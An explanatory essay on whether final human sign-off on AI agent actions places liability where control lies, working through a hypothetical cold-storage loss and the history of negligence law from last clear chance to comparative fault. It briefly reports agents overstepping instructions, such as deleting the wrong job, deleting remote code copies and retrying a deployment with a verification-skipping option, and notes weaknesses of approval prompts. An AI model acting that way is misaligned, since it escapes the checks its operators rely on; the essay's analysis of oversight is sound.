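# Does final human sign-off on AI actions place blame where control lies?

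## What an approval step is, and how negligence is judged

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its core is a language model, which only produces text on its own. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as the model, the "harness" (the software that gives the model its tools and passes its commands on), the environment where those commands take effect, and the person or institution that handed over the task. The harness turns the model's text into actions, so a company can also stop those actions there.

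At an approval step, an AI agent proposes an action or a plan, and nothing happens until a person, the approver, answers yes or no. The approver may have set the task or may just be the engineer on duty. Companies add approval steps to catch mistakes, but the steps also attach a person's name to each approved action. If the action does harm, the approver is easy to find and blame, but may not be the person who could best have prevented it. Courts have long faced similar questions in negligence cases. They once gave decisive weight to who had the last clear chance to avoid an accident, and later moved towards dividing fault among everyone who had been careless.

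### Forms of approval

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows how the common forms work in practice.

The narrowest approval step is a prompt for a single command. In the setting that Anthropic's *Permission modes* labels Manual, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). The approver sees the proposed command and can allow or refuse it. Some prompts also let the approver say yes and switch the whole session to a mode with fewer prompts. The command's text may reveal little about its effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user had told it to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt at that point would have shown an ordinary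 delete command, and the approver would have had to know whose job it was in order to refuse it.

Approval of a plan comes earlier. The agent reads files, explores, and writes out what it intends to do, normally without editing any source code until the approver accepts. The approver has a good deal of room here: accept the plan and check each edit, accept it and leave the rest to automated review, send it back with comments, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. The weakness is that a plan describes commands the agent has not yet written. Someone who approves "update the controller settings" has agreed to a line of code that nobody has seen. (There is a small trap in the terminal version as well. Shift+Tab usually switches modes, but while a plan is waiting the same keys approve it.)

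When a person reviews finished work, the agent completes the task first and then hands over the result, often as a "pull request", a bundle of proposed changes that a colleague reads before merging it into shared code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, where research agents work overnight and return pull requests by morning. The reviewer can compare old and new code line by line, run tests, and accept, reject or ask for changes. Zhu and Cai regard coding as a favourable case for checking, since people can often reverse a failed change. They add that tests cover only part of what a program should do, and that tests an agent wrote may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as its code. Review also comes too late to stop anything the agent did to a live system while working, and the reviewer may learn of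 a harmful command hours later or never.

Sign-off before a change goes live lets a person review the finished work before it reaches the system that customers depend on. The approver sees the whole change, along with any test results the organisation requires, and can release it or hold it back. This protection depends on the agent being unable to bypass sign-off. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification.

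Prompts that ask users to approve a single command are becoming less common. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as risky. Manual approvals return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic argued that manual review had become a habit, citing figures that users approved 97% of command prompts but rejected 39% of plans, and that paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Organisations can still write rules that require a prompt, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

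### Approval and monitoring

A person who monitors a running system has a different job from an approver. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user, who is an "approver" at the fourth level and an "observer" at the fifth. The approver supplies missing passwords, helps when the agent gets stuck and signs off on consequential actions. The observer can read the activity logs and can control the agent only with an emergency off-switch.

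If the person does nothing, a command that needs approval waits, but one that is only monitored runs. An approver is asked for a decision and can, at least in principle, take time over it, whereas a monitor has to notice the problem unprompted and act before the damage is done. The person at the wheel of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was a monitor. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the system gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

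Chiodo and colleagues instead classify arrangements by how much the human's answer can change what the machine produces. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only let the process continue or stop it, like a driver who can only take or ignore the one route a navigation program suggests. In an "endpoint action", the human finishes the job, for instance by choosing among several routes. "Involved interaction" is a back-and-forth with no preset limit on the number of exchanges.

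By this test, a yes-or-no prompt to approve a command is trivial monitoring, even though the agent waits for the answer. A plan that the approver can keep sending back looks more like involved interaction. The classification does not fit perfectly, because an agent that is refused may look for another way to do the task, and the refusal has then changed what happens next. It is still useful for correcting the idea that whoever approves an action controls it, because a veto is a narrow power and is of little use to an approver who cannot tell when to use it.

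### The cold-storage case

Suppose a cold-storage company keeps other firms' goods in refrigerated warehouses and uses an AI agent to maintain its control software. During a maintenance session, the agent proposes a command that would switch off the refrigeration. This is the session's sixtieth approval prompt. An engineer approves it, and goods worth $1,000,000 spoil.

The case is invented, but agents do make this kind of error. Anthropic's list of its own incidents includes an agent that deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and another that tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes both to an overeager model that took initiative in ways the user had not intended.

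Two companies and one employee contributed to the loss. The developer built the AI model and the agent product (in reality these may be two firms), designed the layout of the prompt, and set the default rules for when one appears. The deployer, the cold-storage company, gave the agent the power to send commands to the refrigeration, decided which commands needed approval, and set the engineer's workload. It may also have been able to block the command outright. Claude Code, for example, accepts "deny rules" that block an action in every mode without prompting anyone. The engineer, an employee of the deployer, could only choose between the prompt's two answers.

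The customer who owned the goods gave the agent no task and saw no prompt. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people like this customer from the party that delegates a task and the person who operates the system, and argue that affected people need their own channels for complaint and remedy.

The prompt might have read "stop all compressors", or it might have shown a restart of a service with a cryptic name. The engineer might have had ten minutes or ten seconds, and there may or may not have been a temperature alarm. Who was careless depends heavily on these details, even though they don't change the order of events.

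### Three questions that run together

Who acted last? Among the people involved, the engineer did, and a log can settle the point. (The agent ran the command after the approval, but no court can hold a piece of software liable.)

After a loss, courts, managers, colleagues and the press decide in practice whom to hold responsible, and they can get it wrong.

Deciding who could best have prevented the harm requires imagining how events could have gone differently and comparing what each party knew, what it had the power to change, and how much of a burden the change would have been.

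It is easy to confuse who acted last with who could best have prevented a loss, partly because in many everyday accidents the same person acted last, gets the blame and could have prevented it. If the screen read "stop all compressors" and a rested engineer with plenty of time clicked yes, the engineer acted last, will probably get the blame, and could easily have avoided the loss. If the screen showed an unlabelled service name instead, the engineer still acted last and may well still get the blame. But the developer could have made the prompt state the consequence, and the deployer could have kept the agent away from the compressors. Either step looks more promising than hoping that the engineer would guess. Chiodo and colleagues urge caution for much this reason. They note that holding the human liable can seem natural, since that person often has final control, yet the failure often comes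 from things over which the person had little control.

### Negligence in outline

Negligence is a tort, a wrong for which the injured party (the plaintiff) can sue the alleged wrongdoer (the defendant) for money. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury the law recognises.

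In the cold-storage case the customer is the plaintiff, and the company's duty is the easiest to establish. The New York State Senate's *Duty of Care; Contractual Limitation of Warehouse's Liability* (2014), a section of the state's commercial code, makes a warehouse liable for loss of goods caused by failing to take the care a reasonably careful person would take in similar circumstances. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the warehouse owes nothing for losses that such care could not have avoided. The storage contract may also cap the damages. If the cap were $200,000, the customer could be $800,000 short and would have a reason to look for other defendants.

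Breach means falling below the required standard of care, and a court would have to judge it separately for each defendant. It would ask whether a reasonably careful engineer, faced with that text on that screen, would have refused. It would also ask whether a reasonably careful warehouse operator would have let an agent switch off the refrigeration with the approval of one person who was sixty prompts into a session. The court could find that both were careless, or only one.

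Damage is easy to establish because the spoiled goods are property. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as the revenue a restaurant loses when its delivery never arrives.

Causation has two parts. The plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened without the breach (the "but-for" test), and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm (lawyers call this proximate cause). It is easy to foresee that food will spoil when refrigeration stops. More than one person's conduct can meet the but-for test. The goods would have survived if the engineer had refused approval, if the company had blocked the command, or perhaps if the developer had designed a clearer prompt. The test does not single out the engineer for acting last, and other rules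 divide the loss among careless parties.

The developer's position is less certain. A customer might rely on products liability, which makes a commercial seller liable for harm from a defective product however careful the seller was. The customer would then have to prove the defect, but not carelessness. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, addressed AI and negligence in a non-binding statement in 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the panel thought a developer was more likely to be liable the more its system could do without human input. If that is right, an approval step may help the developer's defence even where it does little to protect the goods.

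Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who carelessly causes a crash while driving a company car on company business. Approving prompts was the engineer's job, so if the approval was negligent, the company is liable to the customer even if its managers did nothing wrong. The engineer is generally liable too, but the employer is usually the one with money or insurance.

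Vicarious liability does not extend to the AI agent. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, the Taskforce reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot itself be liable, so there is no liability for anyone else to take on. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a person's negligent misuse of AI. Oddly, this means that in the cold-storage case the customer can hold the company liable through the engineer only if the engineer was careless. If the engineer behaved reasonably, the customer must find carelessness elsewhere in the company, most likely in how it set the permissions and the workload. The Taskforce identified an exception for "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done by an AI even if it was not negligent in using one.

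### Liability, blame and discipline

Holding someone responsible can mean making them pay, thinking worse of them, or punishing them at work. Legal liability is mostly about who pays, which may not be the person who made the mistake. An insurer may cover the bill, or an employer may owe it for an employee's mistake. Moral blame doesn't transfer this way. It depends on what a person knew or should have known and what they could fairly have done about it, so a company can owe the full $1,000,000 whether the engineer deserves little blame or a great deal.

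An employer decides on discipline itself, within the limits of employment law, and can give a warning, withhold a bonus or dismiss the employee. It doesn't need to sue or to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The cold-storage company could pay the customer in full and dismiss the engineer in the same week, before anyone had examined why the agent was able to switch off the refrigeration. The company would also be investigating an accident that its own permissions and staffing may have helped cause.

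## The last clear chance rule

A company that dismisses the engineer for clicking yes is relying on an old intuition that whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident should be held responsible for it. English and American courts once made a version of this into law. The legal rule was narrower than the intuition because it mattered only when the injured person had also been careless. Its main use was to let that person recover damages that another rule would have denied them entirely.

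### The bar on careless plaintiffs

In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), the plaintiff left a public house in Derby at dusk and rode through the streets as fast as his horse could go. The defendant, who was repairing a house, had put a pole across part of the road, leaving another way past. The plaintiff hit the pole, fell with his horse and was seriously injured. A witness testified that there was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards, and that a man riding less hard might have avoided it. There was no evidence that the plaintiff was drunk. The jury found for the defendant, and the King's Bench refused a new trial. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, held that a plaintiff could succeed in such a claim only if the obstruction was the defendant's fault and the plaintiff had taken ordinary care to avoid it.

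This became the rule of contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was also careless recovers nothing. Under the strict rule, even a slightly careless rider recovered nothing.

In *Butterfield* the plaintiff's carelessness came last, since the pole was already up when he galloped into it. The Yale law professor Fleming James, in *Last Clear Chance* (1938), points out that the same was true of all the earliest cases, from 1798 to 1810. The judges may therefore have been following an older principle that people whose own act directly brought on their damage have no claim, which makes the order of events crucial. For the next thirty years, though, most English courts ignored the order and asked only whether the plaintiff had been at fault. In 1828, after a moving boat ran down an anchored one whose crew were all below deck, the judge told the jury that the anchored boat's owners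 must lose if both sides had been careless. Juries did not always follow this rule. In 1839 one jury found fault on both sides and awarded half the damages, and the court let the verdict stand.

### The donkey in the road

The owner of a donkey had tied its forefeet together and left it to graze on a public road about eight yards wide. A wagon drawn by three horses came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with its driver some way behind the horses. The wagon knocked the donkey down and ran over it, and the donkey died soon afterwards. The owner sued the driver's employer.

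The trial judge told the jury that leaving a fettered donkey on the highway might well be illegal, but that the owner should still win if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care. The jury awarded the owner forty shillings. The defendant's lawyer asked for a new trial on respectable grounds. He argued that the donkey would have lived but for its owner's unlawful act, and that under *Butterfield* neither side can sue when both are at fault.

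The Court of Exchequer rejected this in *Davies v. Mann* (1842). The defendant had never denied that the donkey was lawfully in the road, but the court thought the result would have been the same if it had been there unlawfully. The driver could have avoided the animal by taking proper care and had not done so. If the owner's earlier fault excused the driver, a driver could also justify running over goods left on the highway, or a man lying asleep there, or deliberately hitting a carriage on the wrong side of the road.

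The later opportunity decided the case because the driver could still slow down as the wagon came down the slope. The donkey could not get out of the way, and nothing suggests that its owner was there to move it. The judges reconciled this with *Butterfield* by holding that a plaintiff's carelessness bars a claim only if the plaintiff could have avoided the consequences of the defendant's carelessness by taking ordinary care. Unlike the rider in Derby, the donkey's owner could no longer do that by the time the wagon arrived.

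Nobody in the donkey case used the phrase "last opportunity". The High Court of Australia, in *Alford v. Magee* (1952), traced it to John Salmond, whose textbook on torts first appeared in 1907. In Salmond's version, when two careless people cause an accident, only the one who had the last opportunity to avoid it is liable to the other, provided that he knew or ought to have known of the danger. Canadian lawyers called the idea "ultimate negligence" and Americans called it "last clear chance". It shifted the whole loss from one careless party to the other, as when the donkey's owner, who had also been careless, recovered his forty shillings in full.

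### Helpless and inattentive plaintiffs

The fullest American statement of the rule comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose "Restatements" set out judge-made law as numbered rules. Restatements do not bind courts, but many courts adopt their wording. *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 467* (1965) bars careless plaintiffs from recovering damages unless the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the harm. Sections 479 and 480 define this exception for two kinds of plaintiff.

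Section 479 deals with the helpless plaintiff, who just before the harm cannot avoid it even with reasonable care, like a driver trapped in a car that has stalled on a railway line. This plaintiff recovers if the defendant then had an opportunity to prevent the harm and carelessly failed to use it. The defendant must either have known of the plaintiff's situation and had reason to realise the danger, or have been able to discover it by being as watchful as the law then required. Actual knowledge is unnecessary, as the Court of Appeals of Tennessee (1981) explained, but the defendant must have had a duty to look. James notes that a trespasser in a place where nobody would expect one had to prove that the defendant had actually seen him.

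Section 480 deals with the inattentive plaintiff, who could still avoid the danger by paying attention. This plaintiff recovers only if the defendant actually knew of the plaintiff's situation and realised, or had reason to realise, that the plaintiff was not paying attention and so was unlikely to notice the danger in time. A defendant who failed to see the plaintiff but should have been looking is not liable under this section. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1979) read the "then existing" opportunity in section 479 as one that exists just before the accident, when the plaintiff is already helpless, because otherwise inattentive plaintiffs could use section 479 to escape the stricter test in section 480.

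James gives the example of a deaf man who walks towards a streetcar track without looking. The motorman watches him for a long time and rings the gong, but never realizes that the man can't hear it. The streetcar needs forty feet to stop, while the man could stop at once, so the man has the later chance to avoid the collision. Most American courts nevertheless let such a plaintiff recover damages and called the rule last clear chance. If the motorman had carelessly failed to see the man at all, nearly every court would have denied recovery, even though the timing would have been the same. "Last" had become a poor description of the rule in these cases, since courts gave more weight to an earlier chance that the defendant knew about than to a later one that the plaintiff had overlooked.

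### What made a chance clear

In the cases that depended on the word "clear", defendants often escaped liability even though they had acted last, because they lacked the knowledge, time or means to prevent the harm.

*The Last Hurrah for Last Clear Chance* (2018), in a Georgia defence lawyers' journal, describes a case in which a vehicle struck an apparently drunk man as he was leaving a liquor store after dark. The trial judge had instructed the jury on last clear chance. The Georgia Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because the rule requires the driver to have seen the man and to have had reason to realise he was helpless, and there was no evidence of this.

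The Arizona Court of Appeals (1980) cited an Idaho decision that there was no last clear chance when the danger became apparent only six or seven tenths of a second before the accident. According to James, courts usually allowed the defendant the time a normal person needs to react to something unforeseen, perhaps a second.

A person has a last clear chance only if they have the means to avoid the accident. In a 1968 case before the Court of Appeals of Kentucky, a driver named Fields supposedly had the last clear chance to avoid an overtaking truck. To use it, he would have had to spot the truck in his mirror, judge that it was out of control, get his own vehicle moving and deal with oncoming traffic at a bridge. The court concluded that he had "no chance, last, clear, or otherwise".

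Courts never fully agreed on how clear a chance had to be. James reports that in New York and Ohio the defendant had to have actually discovered the danger, while a Kansas court held in 1933 that a chance was clear if a watchful person would have discovered it. A judge who disagreed with the main opinion in *Jones v. Knutson* complained that some courts had come to treat "clear" as a synonym for "highly improbable".

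### The car with the bad brake

A defendant may have had no last chance to avoid an accident because of their own earlier fault. In the leading case, a British Columbia Electric Railway car killed Benjamin Sands at a level crossing. According to CaseMine's commentary on the case, *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, the jury found that Sands had been careless in not watching for traffic. But the car had a defective brake and was going too fast, so its driver could not stop in time.

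The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, held the company liable in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (decided in 1915 but usually cited as 1916). On a strict view of timing, the company seemed to have had no last chance to miss, because Sands had been careless and nobody on the car could have saved him once he was in danger. But the Privy Council treated a defendant who would have had the last opportunity but for its own negligence as having had it. Salmond gave the example of a drunk carter who hits another vehicle. The carter can't excuse himself by saying that he was asleep at the bottom of his cart and so had no opportunity to avoid the collision. As James quotes the judgment, the company would otherwise do better if it had "supplied a bad brake but a good motorman" than if the brake worked and the motorman was careless. The Supreme Court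 of Canada later called this kind of fault "disabling negligence", which comes before the plaintiff's own negligence but has effects that outlast it.

James noticed a gap in this logic. Sands had also made himself unable to avoid the crash, by not looking. If the company's earlier fault still counts at the time of the crash, it is hard to see why the victim's does not. Most American courts therefore refused to follow *Loach*. They reasoned that a driver who does his best with the equipment he has commits no new wrong, even if someone should have given him better equipment. Some courts made an exception for headlights. The torts scholar Fowler Harper defended the exception, arguing that a duty to notice danger is worthless without a duty to provide the means of noticing it, but he would still have excused a defendant who saw the danger and could not stop. James could find no basis for treating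 headlights differently from brakes.

### Reasons for the rule, and objections

Judges usually explained the rule by calling the later act the "proximate" cause of the harm and the earlier one only a condition or a remote cause. This explanation does not hold up well. When two careless drivers collide, the first driver's carelessness bars him from suing the second, but it does not bar his passenger. The High Court of Australia took this example from Salmond and added that the first driver's negligence cannot be a cause of the crash in one lawsuit and not in the other. James makes a similar point about last clear chance itself. An innocent bystander could recover from the earlier wrongdoer as well as the later one, so the earlier fault was still a legal cause of the harm. It was called "remote" only when the earlier wrongdoer was suing. According to *Loss Apportionment in Negligence Cases*,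 lawyers generally recognised that causation failed to explain either the bar or the exception.

A better explanation is that courts disliked the bar and wanted a way around it. James thought most people wanted to divide the loss roughly in proportion to each side's fault. Judges refused to do this openly, and the last clear chance rule served as a substitute. It often gave a tolerable answer because ignoring a danger in front of you usually seems worse than failing to prepare for one. The US Supreme Court made the same assumption in 1927, when it described the person with the later opportunity as the more culpable. This explanation also fits the case of the deaf pedestrian. A motorman who watches him for a long time and still doesn't stop seems more to blame than one who failed to look, and courts treated the motorman who watched more harshly.

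The Exchequer's example of the sleeping man suggests that the rule preserves an incentive. A driver who comes upon someone else's carelessness should still have a reason to brake, and excusing him would remove it. Someone who can still prevent the harm should not escape liability by blaming someone who no longer can. But outside *Loach*, the rule could also reward bad preparation. A streetcar company might be liable if its motorman failed to look, but not if it had also neglected the brakes so badly that looking would have done no good. James complained that a defendant could sometimes reduce its liability by being more negligent.

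Courts also found the rule hard to apply. James imagines a pedestrian, lost in thought, whose path slowly converges with a streetcar's while the motorman counts his fares. In Connecticut, the pedestrian's claim depended on whether the motorman could have prevented the collision after the pedestrian crossed the line of the car's overhang. A precaution that would have worked only an instant earlier didn't count. Since neither man was looking, neither knew he had the chance that the court was trying to measure. James believed juries mostly ignored the complicated instructions and compared the parties' faults anyway, but an appeals court could still overturn the verdict if the judge had misstated the rule.

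*Alford* arose from a collision between a car and a motorcycle in which the important events took two or three seconds. The trial judge ended his explanation of last opportunity by admitting to the jury that it was not a very clear doctrine, and the case had to be retried. The High Court wrote of Salmond's formula that "the intended panacea has been almost a poison". It thought the older cases rested on a broader idea, that the parties' positions were sometimes so different that it would be unfair to treat the plaintiff as responsible for his own harm, for instance because the defendant had been "master of the situation" and had chosen to run a risk. By 1919 Salmond had given up on the problem and concluded that the only satisfactory course was to divide the loss, as the admiralty courts did between ships. Most legal systems that had used last clear chance eventually did so.

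### The engineer's chance

In the cold-storage case the customer was not careless, so they don't need the last clear chance rule. They can sue everyone whose negligence caused the loss, in whatever order they acted. James describes an early nineteenth-century principle that let a victim recover only from the last responsible wrongdoer, but by 1938 it was almost obsolete as a limit on defendants' liability. The argument that the engineer's click clears the company or the developer just because it came last is closer to that principle than to *Davies v. Mann*.

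The rule does fit a dispute between the wrongdoers. Suppose that the company was careless in letting the agent control the compressors, pays the customer $1,000,000, and then sues the engineer to get it back, though it would probably recover little. Under the old bar, the company would lose unless it could show that the engineer had the last clear chance. James cites a 1923 Colorado case in which one wrongdoer had to compensate an innocent third party and then recovered the money from another wrongdoer, who had the last clear chance.

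If the screen read "stop all compressors" and the engineer had ten minutes, *Davies v. Mann* supports the company's case, because the engineer, like the wagon driver, faced an obvious danger and had time to avoid it. If the screen showed only the restart of a service with a cryptic name, ordinary care might not have revealed any danger. In that case the engineer was not negligent, and the company loses regardless of who had the last chance to prevent the harm.

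A refrigerated warehouse may take hours to warm up. If there was a temperature alarm and a manager could have restarted the compressors before the goods spoiled, the company was inattentive rather than helpless under the Restatement. It could then recover only by showing that the engineer actually knew the compressors were going off and had reason to realise that nobody else was watching. It could not show this if the engineer approved the command without understanding it.

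If there was no alarm and nobody else could step in, the company was helpless and section 479 applies. The engineer is then liable for missing what proper vigilance would have revealed, and the dispute is about how much vigilance the job required at the sixtieth prompt. The old law made little allowance for tiredness. James writes that failing to look when a reasonable person would look is a wrong, even if it comes from a habit that a psychologist would call inevitable. On this view, approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many approval requests, is no excuse for missing a plain warning. But James also judges people by what an ordinary person could have done in their situation. Someone who looks and can't see because the light is poor has done nothing wrong, though whoever should have provided better lighting may have. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who reads a cryptic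 prompt and can't tell what it means, and to whoever should have made it clearer.

The company could reply that the engineer, unlike the driver at the Kentucky bridge, could always have avoided the harm, because refusing takes one click, and that a careful person should refuse a command they don't understand. That is fair if the command stood out. But if many of the previous fifty-nine prompts were just as obscure, refusing every unclear one would have meant abandoning the maintenance, and nothing marked this command as the one to stop. The engineer could still have refused it, but that was hardly a clear chance to save the goods.

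Under *Loach*, it matters who took the chance away. An engineer who muted the alarms or came to work drunk is like Salmond's carter, and can't use having seen nothing as an excuse. But the company set the workload and the developer laid out the prompt, and under *Loach* one person does not answer for a chance that someone else's negligence destroyed. *Loach* could count against the company if the customer had been careless too, say by ignoring a request to move its goods out before the maintenance. The company would plead that carelessness, and the customer would reply that the company, through its engineer, could still have refused the command. If the company then argued that no engineer could have understood that screen, a court following *Loach* could treat the company as having had the chance that a readable prompt and a lighter workload would have given it.

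Most American courts would have found the company not liable, unless they regarded a prompt as more like a headlight than a brake. Under that approach, a company with an unreadable prompt and a careful engineer would be better off than one with a readable prompt and a careless engineer. The Privy Council had refused to accept that result for brakes.

The High Court of Australia's looser test may best suit the company's claim against its engineer. The company had set the agent's permissions and the engineer's workload. The engineer was still master of the situation when the prompt appeared if it gave a plain warning and ten minutes to read it. If it gave only a cryptic name and ten seconds, that description fits the company better.

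## The comparative fault rule

The admiralty courts that Salmond took as his model had long split the damage equally when both ships in a collision were at fault. From 1911, a British statute required them to divide it according to each ship's degree of fault. Comparative fault applies the same idea on land, dividing responsibility by percentage among those at fault. A person who was 30% responsible for their own $100,000 loss can recover $70,000, whereas under contributory negligence they would have recovered nothing.

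### Britain's 1945 Act

Britain made the change in the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*. Being partly at fault no longer defeats a claim. Instead, the court reduces the claimant's damages by as much as it thinks "just and equitable", taking account of the claimant's share of responsibility for the damage. The Act sets no cut-off, so a claimant who was mostly to blame can still recover something.

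In *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, Jenny Steele traces the statute of that name to a 1939 proposal by a committee of senior lawyers who were thinking mainly about road accidents. One case that troubled them involved a girl who got off a tram in Glasgow and was crossing the street when a car hit her and dragged her about twenty yards. The driver's insurer twice persuaded a court to set aside a jury verdict in her favour because she had been careless too. She had to go to the House of Lords to get her damages back.

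The committee borrowed the rule for ships, which fit badly. In a collision at sea both sides usually suffer damage, so the court adds up all the losses and divides the total. Steele points out that under this rule, if a miner was partly to blame for the explosion that killed him, his family might have owed the owner a share of the damage to the mine. The final wording avoids this by reducing the claimant's damages and leaving out the defendant's own losses.

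The Act does not mention the last opportunity rule, and its framers did not mean to abolish the reasoning behind it. The 1939 committee denied that there was any such rule and said that the question had always been whose act caused the wrong. Lord Simon, who steered the Act through Parliament, still maintained in a 1948 shipping case that the wagon driver in *Davies v. Mann* had been the sole cause of the collision with the donkey. On that view, a judge could still choose a single cause and never divide the blame.

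Judges gradually stopped doing so. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that the death of a man riding on the outside steps of a dustcart, against instructions, was caused by both his own carelessness and the other side's. Lord Justice Denning explained that courts used to select a single cause to soften the old bar, but could now look at all the causes and apportion the damages. Steele thinks Denning predicted the Act's effect correctly, although other changes in the law of causation helped. The British rules on contributory negligence have hardly changed since 1945, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp (2015).

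### *Li v. Yellow Cab*

California changed its rule through a court decision. In November 1968, Nga Li began a left turn across three oncoming lanes in Los Angeles. Robert Phillips, driving a Yellow Cab taxi toward her, came over a hill at about thirty miles an hour, went through a yellow light and hit the rear of her car. The trial judge found that Phillips had driven at an unsafe speed and that Li had turned when an oncoming vehicle was dangerously close. Because she had been negligent, she recovered nothing.

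The Supreme Court of California, in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), reversed that judgment and replaced contributory negligence with comparative fault. Its main reason was that if liability depends on fault, the amount of liability should depend on the amount of fault. It added that juries were already dividing losses haphazardly, by finding for careless plaintiffs and quietly reducing the damages. Lewis Powell, later a US Supreme Court justice, had thought the same behaviour was a reason to keep contributory negligence, as a check on juries' sympathy for plaintiffs.

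Two of the California judges dissented because they thought the decision belonged to the legislature, which had written contributory negligence into the state's civil code in 1872. The majority agreed that the code contained that rule, with an exception for last clear chance, but did not believe the legislators had meant to stop the courts from developing the law further.

The court abolished the last clear chance exception along with the bar. It saw the exception as a remedy for the harshness of all-or-nothing liability, and thought that keeping it would now give some plaintiffs a windfall. Suppose a plaintiff was 40% at fault but the defendant had the last chance to avoid the accident. Under the exception, the plaintiff would recover all their damages, although their share of the fault justified only 60%. A jury can still consider that the defendant had time to brake and did not, but only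 as part of weighing the two sides' fault.

### Pure and modified rules

In *Li*, the California court adopted "pure" comparative fault, which reduces a plaintiff's damages in proportion to their fault, however large their share. Under a "modified" rule, the plaintiff recovers nothing beyond a cut-off. Some states bar a plaintiff whose fault equals the defendant's, and others bar only a plaintiff whose fault is greater. Supporters of a cut-off argue that it is wrong for the person more at fault to collect from the person less at fault. The court replied that a cut-off only moves the arbitrary line between recovering and getting nothing, since a plaintiff who is 49% at fault recovers 51% of the loss and one who is 50% at fault may get nothing. Wisconsin had tried such a rule, and its courts faced many appeals over whether the two sides were equally at fault.

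Kenneth Abraham and Edward White, in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*, count forty-six American states that let a careless plaintiff recover something, and report that more than half the states use a modified rule. Contributory negligence remains a general bar to recovery in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, and for most claims in the District of Columbia. Those jurisdictions also keep last clear chance as the exception to the bar. In the other states, most courts that have considered the doctrine have dropped it, even where a modified rule can still leave a plaintiff with nothing. Abraham and White suggest this may be because, if the exception applied only to plaintiffs above the fault cut-off, a very careless plaintiff could recover the whole loss while a less careless one received a reduced sum.

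### Several wrongdoers

When more than one defendant is liable, joint and several liability lets the plaintiff collect the full amount from any of them, whatever that defendant's share of the fault. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The difference matters most when one defendant cannot pay, because the other defendants bear that risk under joint and several liability, while the victim bears it under several liability.

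A defendant who has paid more than its share can usually seek contribution, or recover part of the money from the other defendants. Some states divide the damages equally among the defendants, while others divide them by fault. Abraham and White report that nearly every state has its own variation on these rules.

A defendant who acted early may try to avoid liability altogether by pointing to a superseding cause, a later act that legally ends an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. Abraham and White trace this defence to the old principle that only the last wrongdoer was liable. American courts restated that principle in terms of causation and then asked whether the later negligence was a foreseeable result of the earlier negligence. If it was, the earlier wrongdoer remained liable, which left little of the old principle. A person who lends a car to someone visibly drunk is therefore liable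 to anyone the borrower carelessly runs over.

The defence sometimes succeeds. Abraham and White describe a 1962 New York case about heated blocks that rescuers used to warm people exposed to extreme cold. The label did not adequately warn users to leave the insulation on, but the maker's training course for firefighters did. A firefighter forgot the instruction, unwrapped a block and put it against a victim's skin, causing severe burns. The court held that his negligence superseded the maker's.

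The leading Australian case on the point reached the opposite result. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' summary of *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), Chapman drove carelessly, hit another car and ended up unconscious on the road. Dr Cherry stopped to help him. Hearse then drove along, carelessly failed to see the doctor, and killed him. The doctor's estate sued Hearse, and the trial judge ordered Hearse to pay damages and Chapman to contribute a quarter of them.

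Chapman appealed as far as the High Court of Australia, arguing that Hearse's negligence had broken the chain of causation and that the last opportunity rule should, by analogy, put the whole loss on Hearse. The court dismissed the appeal. It held that after a collision on a busy highway on a dark, wet night, it was foreseeable that another car might hit someone who had come to help. The last opportunity rule applied to plaintiffs whose own negligence had helped cause their loss, and this was not such a case. Chapman bore 25% of the damages even though he was lying unconscious when Hearse arrived and could do nothing to save Dr Cherry.

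### How courts set the shares

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) gives two groups of factors for setting percentages of responsibility. The first covers the person's conduct: how far it fell below the required standard, what the person was able to do in the circumstances, and whether they knew about the risk or were indifferent to it. The second covers the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. The Institute's commentary includes the timing of each person's conduct in the second group, so acting last still carries some weight but no longer decides the case.

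English courts consider similar factors in a fixed order. According to a summary of *Tomkins v Royal Mail Group plc* (2005) by the LCCSA, a solicitors' association, the court first assesses how much each side's conduct contributed to the damage and then decides what division would be just and equitable. It can consider how far the defendant departed from reasonable care only in the second step.

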